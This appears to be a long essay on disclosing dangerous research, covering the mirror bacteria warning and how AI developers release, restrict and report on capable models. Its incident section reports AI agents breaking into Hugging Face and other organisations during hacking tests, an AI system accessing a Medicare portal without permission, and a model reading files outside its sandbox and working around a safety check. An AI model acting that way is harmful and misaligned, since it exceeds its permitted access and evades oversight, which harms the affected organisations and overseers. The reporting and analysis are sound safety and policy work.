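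Trade negotiations may settle the matter instead. Britain is negotiating closer alignment with EU food rules, and Clarke (2026) reports in *High Court ruling on gene editing puts SPS deal at risk* that in June its negotiators were seeking an exemption for gene-edited crops. Matt Ridley, who helped design the lighter English rules and wrote *The EU reset threatens Britain's one clear Brexit win on gene editing* to defend them, claims that the government has since given up on a permanent exemption and will accept a temporary one. If he is right, English farmers will eventually see labels on bags of gene-edited seed, but bread made from category 1 wheat will still be unlabelled.

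## Mirror life: a private assessment followed by a public warning

The scientists who warned about mirror life in December 2024 first studied the danger in private, then published a 299-page report on it. They gave their warning when a mirror organism was probably still at least ten years away, whereas companies put GM soy on sale before most shoppers had heard of it. The mirror life case is a good test of whether people can discuss a danger openly without helping someone to cause it.

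### What mirror bacteria would be

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Life on Earth almost always uses only one of the two. Proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, for example, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. Mirror molecules work normally with each other but often fit badly with ordinary ones.

Mirror molecules are useful in medicine because the body's enzymes cannot easily break them down, so drugs made from them can last longer. Several such drugs are already in clinical trials. The molecules cannot reproduce, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a brief for the Secretary-General, rates their risks as low.

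A mirror bacterium would be a living cell with all these molecules reversed. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, the article in which Adamala, Agashe and colleagues announced the warning, explains that evolution could not produce one, because evolution works in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once. Scientists would have to build it, and they would probably first need to learn how to build an ordinary bacterium from non-living parts, which nobody can do yet.

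The immune system recognises invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules. In experiments, immune cells have had trouble cutting mirror proteins into the fragments they use to identify invaders, and mirror proteins have not reliably triggered antibodies. Ordinary bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy body clears them. It might fail to clear mirror bacteria, which could then multiply and kill even without making a poison. Zadeh, in *The Doomsday Organism*, quotes John Glass, who leads synthetic biology at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States, comparing them to the mucus that suffocates people with cystic fibrosis. Plants and insects seem to have similar weaknesses, so one kind of mirror bacterium might infect an unusually wide range of species.

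Outside the body, viruses called phages infect most bacteria, and tiny animals eat them. Phages could not infect a mirror bacterium, and an animal that swallowed one might be unable to digest it. Mirror bacteria would find less to eat, since many nutrients come in the wrong form for them, but some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no left or right form and are common in nature. Even a slow-growing population can spread if its cells divide faster than they die.

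Scientists could try to make mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not exist outside the laboratory. Adamala and colleagues think evolution or human error could make this safeguard fail, and that someone could remove it fairly easily once a working organism existed. New antibiotics or resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems. The benefits of making mirror bacteria also looked small, because chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror cells.

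No mirror organism exists, so all of this is inferred from how molecules and ordinary bacteria behave. Adamala and colleagues call their analysis "necessarily uncertain". They argue for restraint because the worst outcome would be irreversible, and they do not claim to know how likely it is.

### From a research grant to a warning

Scientists had already raised the basic worry in 1992, when a group wrote in *Science* that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life, and that anyone planning to make them should think about this first. According to Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, major funders supported work toward making them anyway. In 2019, after a workshop on ambitious research ideas, the US National Science Foundation awarded about $4 million to a team that wanted to "design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Chinese and European public funders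 backed related projects.

In the same year, a different funder, Open Philanthropy (an American grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving), began to fund Kevin Esvelt's research on biosecurity. A member of its staff had suggested that mirror life might be worth examining. Ornes describes in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* how Esvelt became more worried as he read about immunity, microbial growth and predators. He was not an expert in most of these fields, so he began to call people who were. In February 2022, at a restaurant outside Washington, he explained his concerns to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist. He hoped Relman would find a mistake, but Relman was troubled instead.

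More scientists joined the discussion in small private meetings. One was Kate Adamala, a biochemist at the University of Minnesota who belonged to the team with the $4 million. She told Zadeh that she changed her mind gradually, and that nobody had just ordered her to stop because the work would kill everyone. In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, she explains that she had been working on one small part of a large problem and knew too little ecology or medicine to see the danger. The others included her early because she also happened to work on biosafety. She thinks the episode shows that scientists can regulate themselves, but adds that "relying on luck should not be standard procedure".

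The private phase gave Esvelt and the others time to find out whether they were wrong before alarming anyone. But it also left researchers with public funding to work towards mirror cells unaware of the problem. Adamala's team learned of it only around 2024, about two years after Esvelt's conversation with Relman. This probably did little harm, because the team was so far from succeeding. A similar delay would be harder to excuse in a field where someone might finish the dangerous experiment within months.

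In late 2024, Glass briefed the security committee of an American engineering biology consortium, whose members had to keep the briefing confidential for a few weeks. Laurie Zoloth, who had objected with Drew Endy to the closed Harvard meeting in 2016, was on the call and was horrified by the danger. Endy and George Church, one of the Harvard organisers, both signed the article, whose manuscript was headed "Confidential: Not for Further Circulation" on every page.

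The article appeared in *Science* on 12 December 2024 with 38 signatories, alongside the 299-page technical report. Some of them had long hoped to create mirror bacteria, and they wrote that most of the group had at first been sceptical about the danger. They recommended that:

- nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous
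- funders should refuse to support research with that goal
- nobody should make a complete set of mirror genes, or of mirror proteins, from which someone could build a cell
- governments should consider monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA.

They wanted no new restrictions on mirror molecules for research or medicine, or on most research into synthetic cells.

### Why they decided to publish

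The technical report concedes that publicity draws attention to a potentially destructive technology and is not always the best response to a threat. It gives two reasons for publishing in this case.

The first is that well-meaning scientists would otherwise probably build the organism. Many had wanted to for years, and several funders had supported them. They might even make it more dangerous without meaning to, for instance by altering it to grow on standard laboratory food. Keeping quiet could not prevent this, because the scientists who needed to change their plans would not know there was a problem.

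The second reason is that the technical barriers were still high enough that a warning would give little practical help to anyone who wanted to cause harm. The report estimates that success within a decade would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, that project took some 13 years and almost $3.8 billion. A small malicious group could not do this alone. It would need legitimate scientists to do the basic research first, and a public warning gives those scientists a reason not to. A RAND scientist replying in Issues in Science and Technology wants a "firebreak", a gap between permitted research and a finished organism that is too wide for such a group to cross. The scientist accepts that this might also block some useful science.

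Unlike the bird flu researchers, who had a working method that a reader could copy, the mirror life group had no organism and no method for making one, so it could be open about the danger without releasing instructions. The idea had been in print since 1992. The group added a long and carefully argued case that the organism might be lethal, which is the kind of information Bostrom had in mind when he described attention hazards.

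Church, one of the signatories, seems less confident about the barriers. He told *Harvard Magazine* that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from published work. Most experts put mirror life ten to 30 years away, and someone who started now might not succeed. But if Church is right, publicity could do more harm than the report suggests.

### When a warning does more good than harm

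A simple calculation separates the two reasons. Let *a* be the chance that well-meaning scientists build the organism if no one warns them, and *b* the chance that someone who wants to cause harm builds it without prompting. If both are small, the total risk without a warning is roughly *a* + *b*.

A warning persuades some of the scientists to stop. If this removes a share *r* of the risk they pose, *a* × (1 − *r*) is left. The warning may also give someone the idea of misusing the technology, which adds a risk of *m*. The total risk is then *a* × (1 − *r*) + *b* + *m*, so the warning lowers it when *a* × *r* is greater than *m*.

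The values below are invented to show how the result can go either way.

| | Disclosure wins | Disclosure loses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that unwarned scientists build it (*a*) | 20% | 2% |
| Share of that chance the warning removes (*r*) | 50% | 25% |
| Risk removed (*a* × *r*) | 10 percentage points | 0.5 points |
| Risk added through misuse (*m*) | 1 point | 1 point |
| Change in total risk | Falls by 9 points | Rises by 0.5 points |

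The report's first reason is, in effect, that *a* is large, and its second is that *m* is small. If both are true, the warning does not have to be very persuasive to lower the risk. In the first column, it has to remove more than 5 per cent of the danger from well-meaning scientists, compared with more than half in the second. The second column might describe a new way of making a weapon, which few respectable laboratories would develop by accident.

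The formula treats building the organism as equally bad whoever does it, but a careful laboratory might keep it contained, while someone who wants to cause harm would release it. If only one in ten of the organisms built by well-meaning scientists escaped, the benefit in the first column would fall from 10 points to 1 and only equal the added risk. People who trust laboratory containment therefore have less reason to favour a public warning. Adamala and colleagues do not trust it, partly because others could repeat the first team's methods without the safeguards.

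The group could also have warned only the relevant laboratories and funders. Suppose that *a* is 20 per cent, and that a private warning removed 20 per cent of the danger from well-meaning scientists and added 0.1 points of misuse. It would lower the risk by 3.9 points, compared with 9 for the public warning. But if publicity added 7 points of misuse, the public warning would lower the risk by only 3 points, and the private one would be better. The report says that safe development of the underlying technologies requires widespread awareness. Chemists, cell biologists and drug companies all work on parts of the problem, so nobody could have drawn up a complete list of people to tell.

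Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and *m* will probably grow as the technology gets cheaper.

### How people responded

*The New York Times* and *The Guardian* covered the warning on the day it came out, but public interest soon faded. Zoloth had expected an outcry and found the silence shocking. In October 2025, Zadeh attended the only talk on mirror life at the iGEM competition's annual gathering in Paris. When the chair polled the audience, most people had heard little or nothing about the subject.

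This may mean that the warning attracted few people who might misuse it, although such people would be unlikely to reveal their interest. It also suggests that *r* is smaller than the authors would like, because the warning cannot persuade young synthetic biologists who have never heard it.

Specialists paid more attention. By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a statement calling for measures to prevent mirror life, which came from that year's Asilomar anniversary meeting. The Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester then hosted meetings on the risks. The National University of Singapore was due to host another in September 2026 to discuss which research to rule out. The International Bioethics Committee of UNESCO, the UN's science and education agency, recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

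The UN Scientific Advisory Board wants countries to agree on clear red lines and better monitoring well before mirror life becomes feasible, perhaps through a dedicated global forum. Zadeh dates its call to March 2026. *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that sits on the board, dates the board's brief to 2025.

The most explicit argument against secrecy is RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), which calls secrecy "infeasible and destabilizing" because the materials and skills are available in many countries. If American scientists worked on mirror life in secret, even for defence, China might suspect a weapon and start its own programme. Kalra and colleagues therefore want the United States to share its risk assessments with China and to promise never to build mirror life, even if it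 suspects that another country is doing so. Keeping this promise would be sensible, because a second mirror organism would not protect anyone from the first.

Governments have done much less. In July, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reported that governments had not yet set out any policy response. Parker and colleagues want them to take the lead in explaining the danger openly, with careful analogies and messages tailored to each audience. In November, Nidhi Kalra and four RAND colleagues were still introducing officials to the basic concept in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026).

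### Whether the restraint has held

Ireland reported in February 2026 that the scientists who issued the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria. Several American funders have said they will not fund such work. The British government's main research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was disappointed that no major scientific body had imposed a moratorium on research that would lead directly to mirror life. He considers such a moratorium an uncontroversial first step.

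So the restraint appears to have held, but it has not yet faced a hard test. Nobody could have built the organism in those two years, and giving it up means forgoing little benefit. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a military advantage and already existed when scientists raised the alarm.

The disagreement is greater over work that has its own uses and would also bring mirror life closer:

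| Type of work | Example | Where opinion stands |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror molecules | A long-lasting drug | Most people want it to continue |
| Intermediate steps | A mirror ribosome | Disputed |
| Mirror organisms | A mirror bacterium | Many scientists and a UNESCO committee oppose creating one |

A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has worked for a decade towards a mirror version, which could produce mirror proteins for new drugs. He has warned against hasty bans, and wrote in 2025 that his laboratory was still years away from making one. Glass says that success would shorten the estimate of ten to 30 years. Fady would prefer that nobody made a mirror ribosome, but could accept one if scientists never put it into a cell.

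RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* points out that no established mechanism exists for deciding which research to restrict and which to monitor. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, thinks the pressure has to come from funders and journals, because scientists need both for their careers. She doubts that a voluntary halt would be enough. When the NIH lifted a three-year pause on some pathogen experiments in 2017, a batch of papers came out so quickly that the work seemed to have continued during the pause.

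### Who took part in the discussion

Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that Glass has said nearly everyone agrees mirror life is a very bad idea. There was less agreement at a workshop in Washington in October 2025, where Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025), in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"*, polled about 125 participants, many of whom worked in university biosafety or federal oversight. Only 27 per cent wanted to prohibit, at this stage, research aimed explicitly at creating mirror organisms, while 31 per cent opposed a ban and 42 per cent were unsure. Asked about the size of the risk, 34 per cent called it very or extremely high, and 36 per cent did not know.

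Gillum and colleagues nevertheless list as a point of consensus that efforts to create self-replicating mirror organisms should not proceed. Their poll does not support this, unless participants changed their minds during the day or objected only to a formal ban. Participants agreed much more about timing, with 80 per cent saying governments should already be considering rules.

Many of these people were not specialists in immunology or microbial ecology, so their uncertainty does not refute the 38 authors. But people like them would have to enforce a ban. Gillum and colleagues argue that the public may reject rules that experts impose without regard to other people's values, so they want repeated consultation that produces results in weeks rather than years.

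The *Science* article invited the public to join the discussion, but by then the group had already made its recommendation. This is easier to defend than the industry's approach to GM crops, because the group recommended holding back and people could still reject that advice. But the public might have asked other questions, such as who should control mirror drugs or how much useful research it would be reasonable to give up for a ban.

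Some critics also care about who funded the work. Coefficient Giving funded Esvelt's early inquiry and supports the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which convenes meetings on the risks and helped pay for the Washington workshop. Zadeh notes that Coefficient Giving is close to effective altruism, a movement in which some people give great weight to dangers that could end humanity, even unlikely ones. Other foundations also support the fund, and the scientific argument does not depend on who paid for it. But a funder that worries about extinction is more likely to look for such dangers, so it would help if some of the people checking the conclusions had other funding.

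### Doubts about the danger

Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, thinks mirror bacteria would do badly in the wild, just as people would in a world where every molecule was reversed. Mirror bacteria would compete with natural organisms that could use far more of the available food. He says supporters of a moratorium have not taken this seriously enough.

Adamala and colleagues did consider food, and concluded that many natural environments contain enough of the nutrients that mirror bacteria could use. Sebastian Oehm, one of the authors, says that fewer predators would make up for slower growth. Ellington's objection is still strong, because the outcome depends on how much food a particular place contains and how quickly the bacteria would die there, and nobody has measured either for a mirror organism. A bacterium that grew poorly in soil might still be dangerous inside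 a human body.

The evidence on immunity is also incomplete. The immune system tells the body's own cells from foreign ones partly by their sugars. Some of these sugars occur in different mirror forms across species, so the immune system might recognise more of a mirror bacterium than the warning implies. However, computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria.

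Other critics object to the priority given to mirror life. Alexander Titus, a computational biologist who sits on an American commission on biotechnology and national security, says it distracts from real and measurable biological threats. Ellington worries that acting 25 years in advance will block discoveries nobody can foresee. His concern is a better argument against broad restrictions than against a narrow ban on building the organism, and the warning would also leave most research alone. At the Geneva event, Gérard Escher of GESDA argued for a few clear red lines instead of a sweeping system meant to anticipate every danger.

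### Measuring the risk without creating it

The obvious way to settle these disputes would be to build and test a weakened mirror bacterium, which the warning was meant to prevent. Less direct research can also make the organism easier to build. To find out whether mirror bacteria could make enough protein to survive, for example, a scientist might have to develop the machinery the bacteria would need.

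In *Gap consolidation of the mirror life evidence base*, Fady, Winthrope and colleagues (2026) warn policymakers that filling every gap in knowledge could accelerate the threat. They suggest concentrating on questions that scientists can answer without making a mirror organism easier to build. Ireland describes two of them: whether the immune system would recognise mirror bacteria and whether antibiotics would work on them. Researchers can expose immune cells to individual mirror molecules and simulate how a drug would bind to a reversed target.

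Such experiments can make one side more likely to be right but probably cannot settle the dispute. If immune cells responded strongly to several mirror molecules, Ellington's side would have a better case, but a whole mirror bacterium might still behave differently. A weak response would support the warning without showing that the bacteria could find enough food. The authors have offered to reconsider if compelling evidence emerges, but these limits make such evidence harder to produce than the offer suggests.

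Adamala and colleagues want research on countermeasures to be open and international, so that no country mistakes another's defensive work for a weapons programme. However, RAND's project on research trajectories aims to "minimise information hazards", which presumably means withholding some details. The two aims are compatible if scientists announce what they are studying and why, and withhold only results that would help someone build the organism.

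Detection is one of the safer subjects. In *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, Nield (2026) reported in November that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life. A detector could help authorities notice an illicit project or a small leak, but Kalra and colleagues warn that once a mirror organism exists, it may be too late to prevent the harm.

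## What AI developers release, restrict and disclose

Scientists warned about mirror life before anyone had created it, but AI developers usually have a finished model when they decide what to publish, and their competitors are usually only a few months behind. Developers have to decide who may use the model, which of its abilities to block, and what to tell the public when it does something it should not.

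### GPT-2 and the first publication norms

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word on about eight million web pages. It could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly convincing prose. The company worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam, so it published a paper and a small version with 124 million parameters but held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter model. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

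Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and let outside researchers study the larger versions. A survey by Cornell University researchers found that readers considered the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the next-largest version. In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean the staged release prevented misuse, or that the model was never good enough to be worth misusing.

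In August, while OpenAI was still withholding the full model, two recent graduates of Brown University trained and released their own model of the same size, using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI's delay had therefore kept a model of that size from the public for about six months. Critics complained that the delay shut out academic researchers, and that calling a product dangerous was good advertising for it.

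The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups, later tried to establish shared norms for such decisions. Its white paper makes six recommendations to researchers, their managers, and conferences and journals. The paper also considers what happens when only some laboratories are careful. A competitor may launch a similar system while the first team is still working on safeguards. A conference may reject a paper because its rules require all data to be public, or a student may reconstruct the withheld part from what the team published.

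Disclosure practices from computer security offered only a partial model, because a convincing fake video exploits a weakness in human eyesight, which no company can fix. The Partnership on AI suggested a pool of outside advisers who would sign confidentiality agreements and help with hard cases. They might include security specialists, people from affected communities and science fiction writers. The advisers could also have helped with another danger the group identified, that a company might protect its commercial secrets while claiming to act responsibly.

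The largest developers now employ outside testers and consult governments, but they still mostly make the final decision themselves.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Once OpenAI had released GPT-2's weights, it could not control how anyone used them. Most leading models now stay on the developer's computers, so the developer can offer different customers different abilities. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models states that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards that block risky requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has checked can use it directly.

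Anthropic had released the previous pair the same way in June. Fable 5 passed risky questions about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older, weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

The safeguards matter because Anthropic judged that the September model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company thought the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, but was somewhat uncertain about this. It also accepts that its filters will block some harmless work.

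Vetting can exclude people with good reasons to use a model. At launch, Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to certain American organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). A hospital in Kenya, for example, could not have used it. Anthropic partly makes up for this by selling a narrower product, Claude Security, to all of its large business customers. It uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code for weaknesses and suggest repairs, which a person then reviews. The customer gets much of the defensive benefit but cannot ask the model arbitrary questions.

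OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, "Critical" for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to receive that rating. A model meets this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber functions first, then extend access to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

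Everyone else would get a version that refuses more requests. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one attempt in 12 still got past the model itself. OpenAI's other protections include programs that check requests and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts. It warned customers that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive work.

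Dataconomy (2026) reported that in April Anthropic had restricted an earlier Mythos model to about 50 organisations, while OpenAI planned to offer its own cyber model more broadly to approved defenders. By September, both companies were selling a filtered model to the public and limiting the strongest functions to people they had vetted. Outsiders still depend heavily on the companies' own tests to know whether the filters work.

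### The case for open weights

Some people would rather not depend on a company's judgement about what they may ask. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser and an advocate for open software, describes users whom a commercial developer might never have served. A New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for the Māori language, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model runs on the phone. The dispute over open release is about the most capable models, and few people want to restrict small ones like these.

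Open-weight models have clear benefits, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists several. An organisation can run such a model on its own computers without sending its data to anyone, and the developer cannot change or withdraw the model later. Researchers can also do types of safety research that require access to the weights.

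Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing open AI models. When OpenAI's systems broke into its network in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A defender that runs its own model avoids the risk that another company's filter will mistake its work for an attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

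The drawback of open weights, as with open biological tools, is that the developer cannot recall the model or keep its safeguards in place. AISI tested two leading Chinese open-weight models on hacking tasks and found that their safeguards barely interfered. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later tested another, Kimi K3. The Decoder reported that it helped with offensive tasks without refusing.

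Most of these models are also less open than the name suggests. Mozilla examined 16 notable releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data. Outsiders can run and alter such a model but cannot fully check how its developers made it, which removes part of the scrutiny that is supposed to justify openness. According to Mozilla, the American government considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it.

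### How much time restriction buys

OpenAI did not give everyone access to Astra's full cyber functions in September. This restriction keeps the functions from attackers only until someone releases an equally capable model without the restriction. How long that takes depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. It measured the lag with an index that combines many tests of ability. The gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had put the lag at around three months in October 2025, according to its *Open-weight models*.

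The lag for individual models varies widely around the average. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score to when that open-weight model's weights became public. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November 2026, matched the score that Claude Fable 5.1 had set 64 days earlier, so anyone could then download a rough equivalent of Anthropic's model in general ability.

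Open-weight models seem to lag further behind in cybersecurity, one of the fields that closed developers restrict, so an equivalent of Mythos 5.1's hacking skills may not be available to download. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also ran the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI considers this second result weaker evidence because it has only a small set of such networks.

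The lag in this field had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so AISI thought it was shrinking. Its test could not show whether open models would keep up with closed models' large jump in April 2026. CAISI's evaluation of the same model was more reassuring. It found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking at release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October Epoch AI put the lag in cyber ability at six to seven months.

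If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model with Astra's cyber ability would arrive between January and April 2027. Defenders would have more time to prepare if they received the closed model before its general release. For example, a two-month head start plus a four-month lag would give them six months.

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders a useful amount of time to fix a single software flaw, since the usual disclosure deadline is 90 days. It is much less useful to an organisation that takes a year to replace an old system. The lag helps only if defenders use it, and one recent result suggests that they have to be quick. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could work out how to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser from repairs that its developers had published but not yet sent to users. This cost about $1,000 for each of six releases. The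 lag gives no protection against this kind of attack, because GLM-5.3 is an open model.

Restriction may itself lengthen the lag. Developers sometimes train a model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. In June, Axios reported that Fable 5 diverts some distillation requests to its weaker substitute, along with those about weapons and hacking. If open-weight developers rely on distillation, they may find restricted abilities harder to copy than general ones. That would fit the longer lag in cybersecurity, although hacking could equally just be harder to learn.

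All of these estimates also assume that somebody keeps releasing capable models openly. The four-month lag reflects the choices of a few companies, mostly Chinese. If just one of them released a capable model openly, that would be enough to end the delay, as one journal was in the horsepox case.

### A warning about codes

Kantrowitz took his best example of the harm done by secrecy from code-breaking, and AI developers had to make decisions in the same field in late 2026. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which cryptographers designed to protect data against quantum computers. Unreleased Claude models had found a method that, in theory, solves some of the underlying mathematical problems faster than earlier methods. At the key sizes used in practice, it is far slower than known methods.

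Anthropic showed drafts of its encryption research to outside cryptographers and the American government, then published the papers and proofs so that others could test them. Mediafax's *AI-ul Anthropic a descoperit o metodă de atac asupra criptării viitorului* reproduces Anthropic's explanation. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, welcomed the work in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), saying that people trust a code only when those with the best tools have tried and failed to break it.

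Despite the private review, researchers heard about the result after a workshop in mid-November, and people online began to speculate that an AI company could break the encryption on which the internet depends. The reviewers then put up an empty web page for a "forthcoming statement", which encouraged the rumours, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* (WSOC-TV). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson tried to calm people by writing that no system in use was in imminent danger. When the papers appeared, NPR concluded that the fears had been unfounded.

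On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, in recent months, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these to the American government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. Three days before the announcement, the government's National Security Agency had told organisations to move to newer forms of encryption immediately. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect those newer standards and were not an immediate threat to the public.

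Delay was easier to justify here than in the bird flu dispute, because a replacement for the weak methods already existed and organisations could start installing it without knowing the mathematics. Two laboratories had already made the discovery independently, so the companies could expect others to make it too, which made an early warning more useful than a long silence.

Defenders will still have little time. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems off the old methods in the first half of 2027, which could be almost seven months after the announcement. Most organisations have fewer engineers and may take longer. If open-weight models catch up in this kind of mathematics as quickly as they have in other areas, some organisations will still be using the old methods when they do. The models that found the weaknesses were not on sale, which should give defenders somewhat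 longer.

The companies were less successful at keeping the public's trust. People who read on 30 November that there was nothing to worry about learned within days that there was cause for concern, though it was not urgent. Anthropic's statement about its papers was accurate, and it could hardly have mentioned the other weaknesses before the government was ready. But reassurance about one discovery can mislead people who are worried about all of them. The companies also consulted only one government about timing, although people everywhere use the same encryption.

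### How quickly developers report incidents

Developers have sometimes disclosed a risk almost immediately. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) came out on 7 August, the day after the company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI gave transparency as its reason. Such an announcement does a company relatively little harm, since customers also learn from it that the next model is very powerful.

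Reports of incidents took longer to appear in the summer of 2026. Several of the incidents involved agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told others |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Full report on 26 August |
| Anthropic models breached three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
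| OpenAI system accessed an Australian Medicare portal | June | August | Told the government on 10 September |

In the first case, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had been taking part in a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI could not have disclosed the incident during that first week because its poor monitoring had missed it.

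The full account took another 37 days, but outsiders helped to produce it. METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI risks, published their own reports on the same day as OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Readers can compare the three versions, as reporters at Asilomar could check the official statement against their notes. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks and did not restart one large run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

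Anthropic's disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face's. Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Hugging Face case may have prompted Anthropic to review its own records. If so, one developer's openness led to another's, but it also means that breaches could go unreported for more than three months when nobody was looking for them.

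Of the three cases, Medicare involves the most troubling conduct. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, so its portal is a sensitive system for an AI to access without permission. OpenAI knew about the access in August but did not report it to the government until 10 September, a delay of at least ten days and perhaps nearly six weeks.

A company can reasonably take weeks to publish a report on an attack, because investigators may get an early account wrong and too much detail could help someone repeat the attack. Neither reason justifies waiting to tell the affected organisation privately, since it may need to check its systems that day. European data protection law generally gives a company 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator. California gives AI developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but defines the term mainly by deaths, injuries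 and catastrophic risks, so an intrusion that hurt nobody may not count.

Developers disclose some smaller incidents in the system cards they publish with new models. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw the model read files outside the area it was supposed to stay in. The company rated the severity as low and said it was reporting the incident for transparency. It also reports that the model worked around a safety check to complete a user's task in fewer than one in 10,000 of the responses the company monitored.

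Anthropic also disclosed that it had raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misbehaving model from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents had made it less certain. A company that wanted only to reassure people would probably have left this out. But Anthropic chose the scale and rated its own model on it, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much danger "low" covers.

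### Who takes part in decisions about AI

Company leaders and governments have made most of the recent decisions about how fast to develop AI. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between the companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

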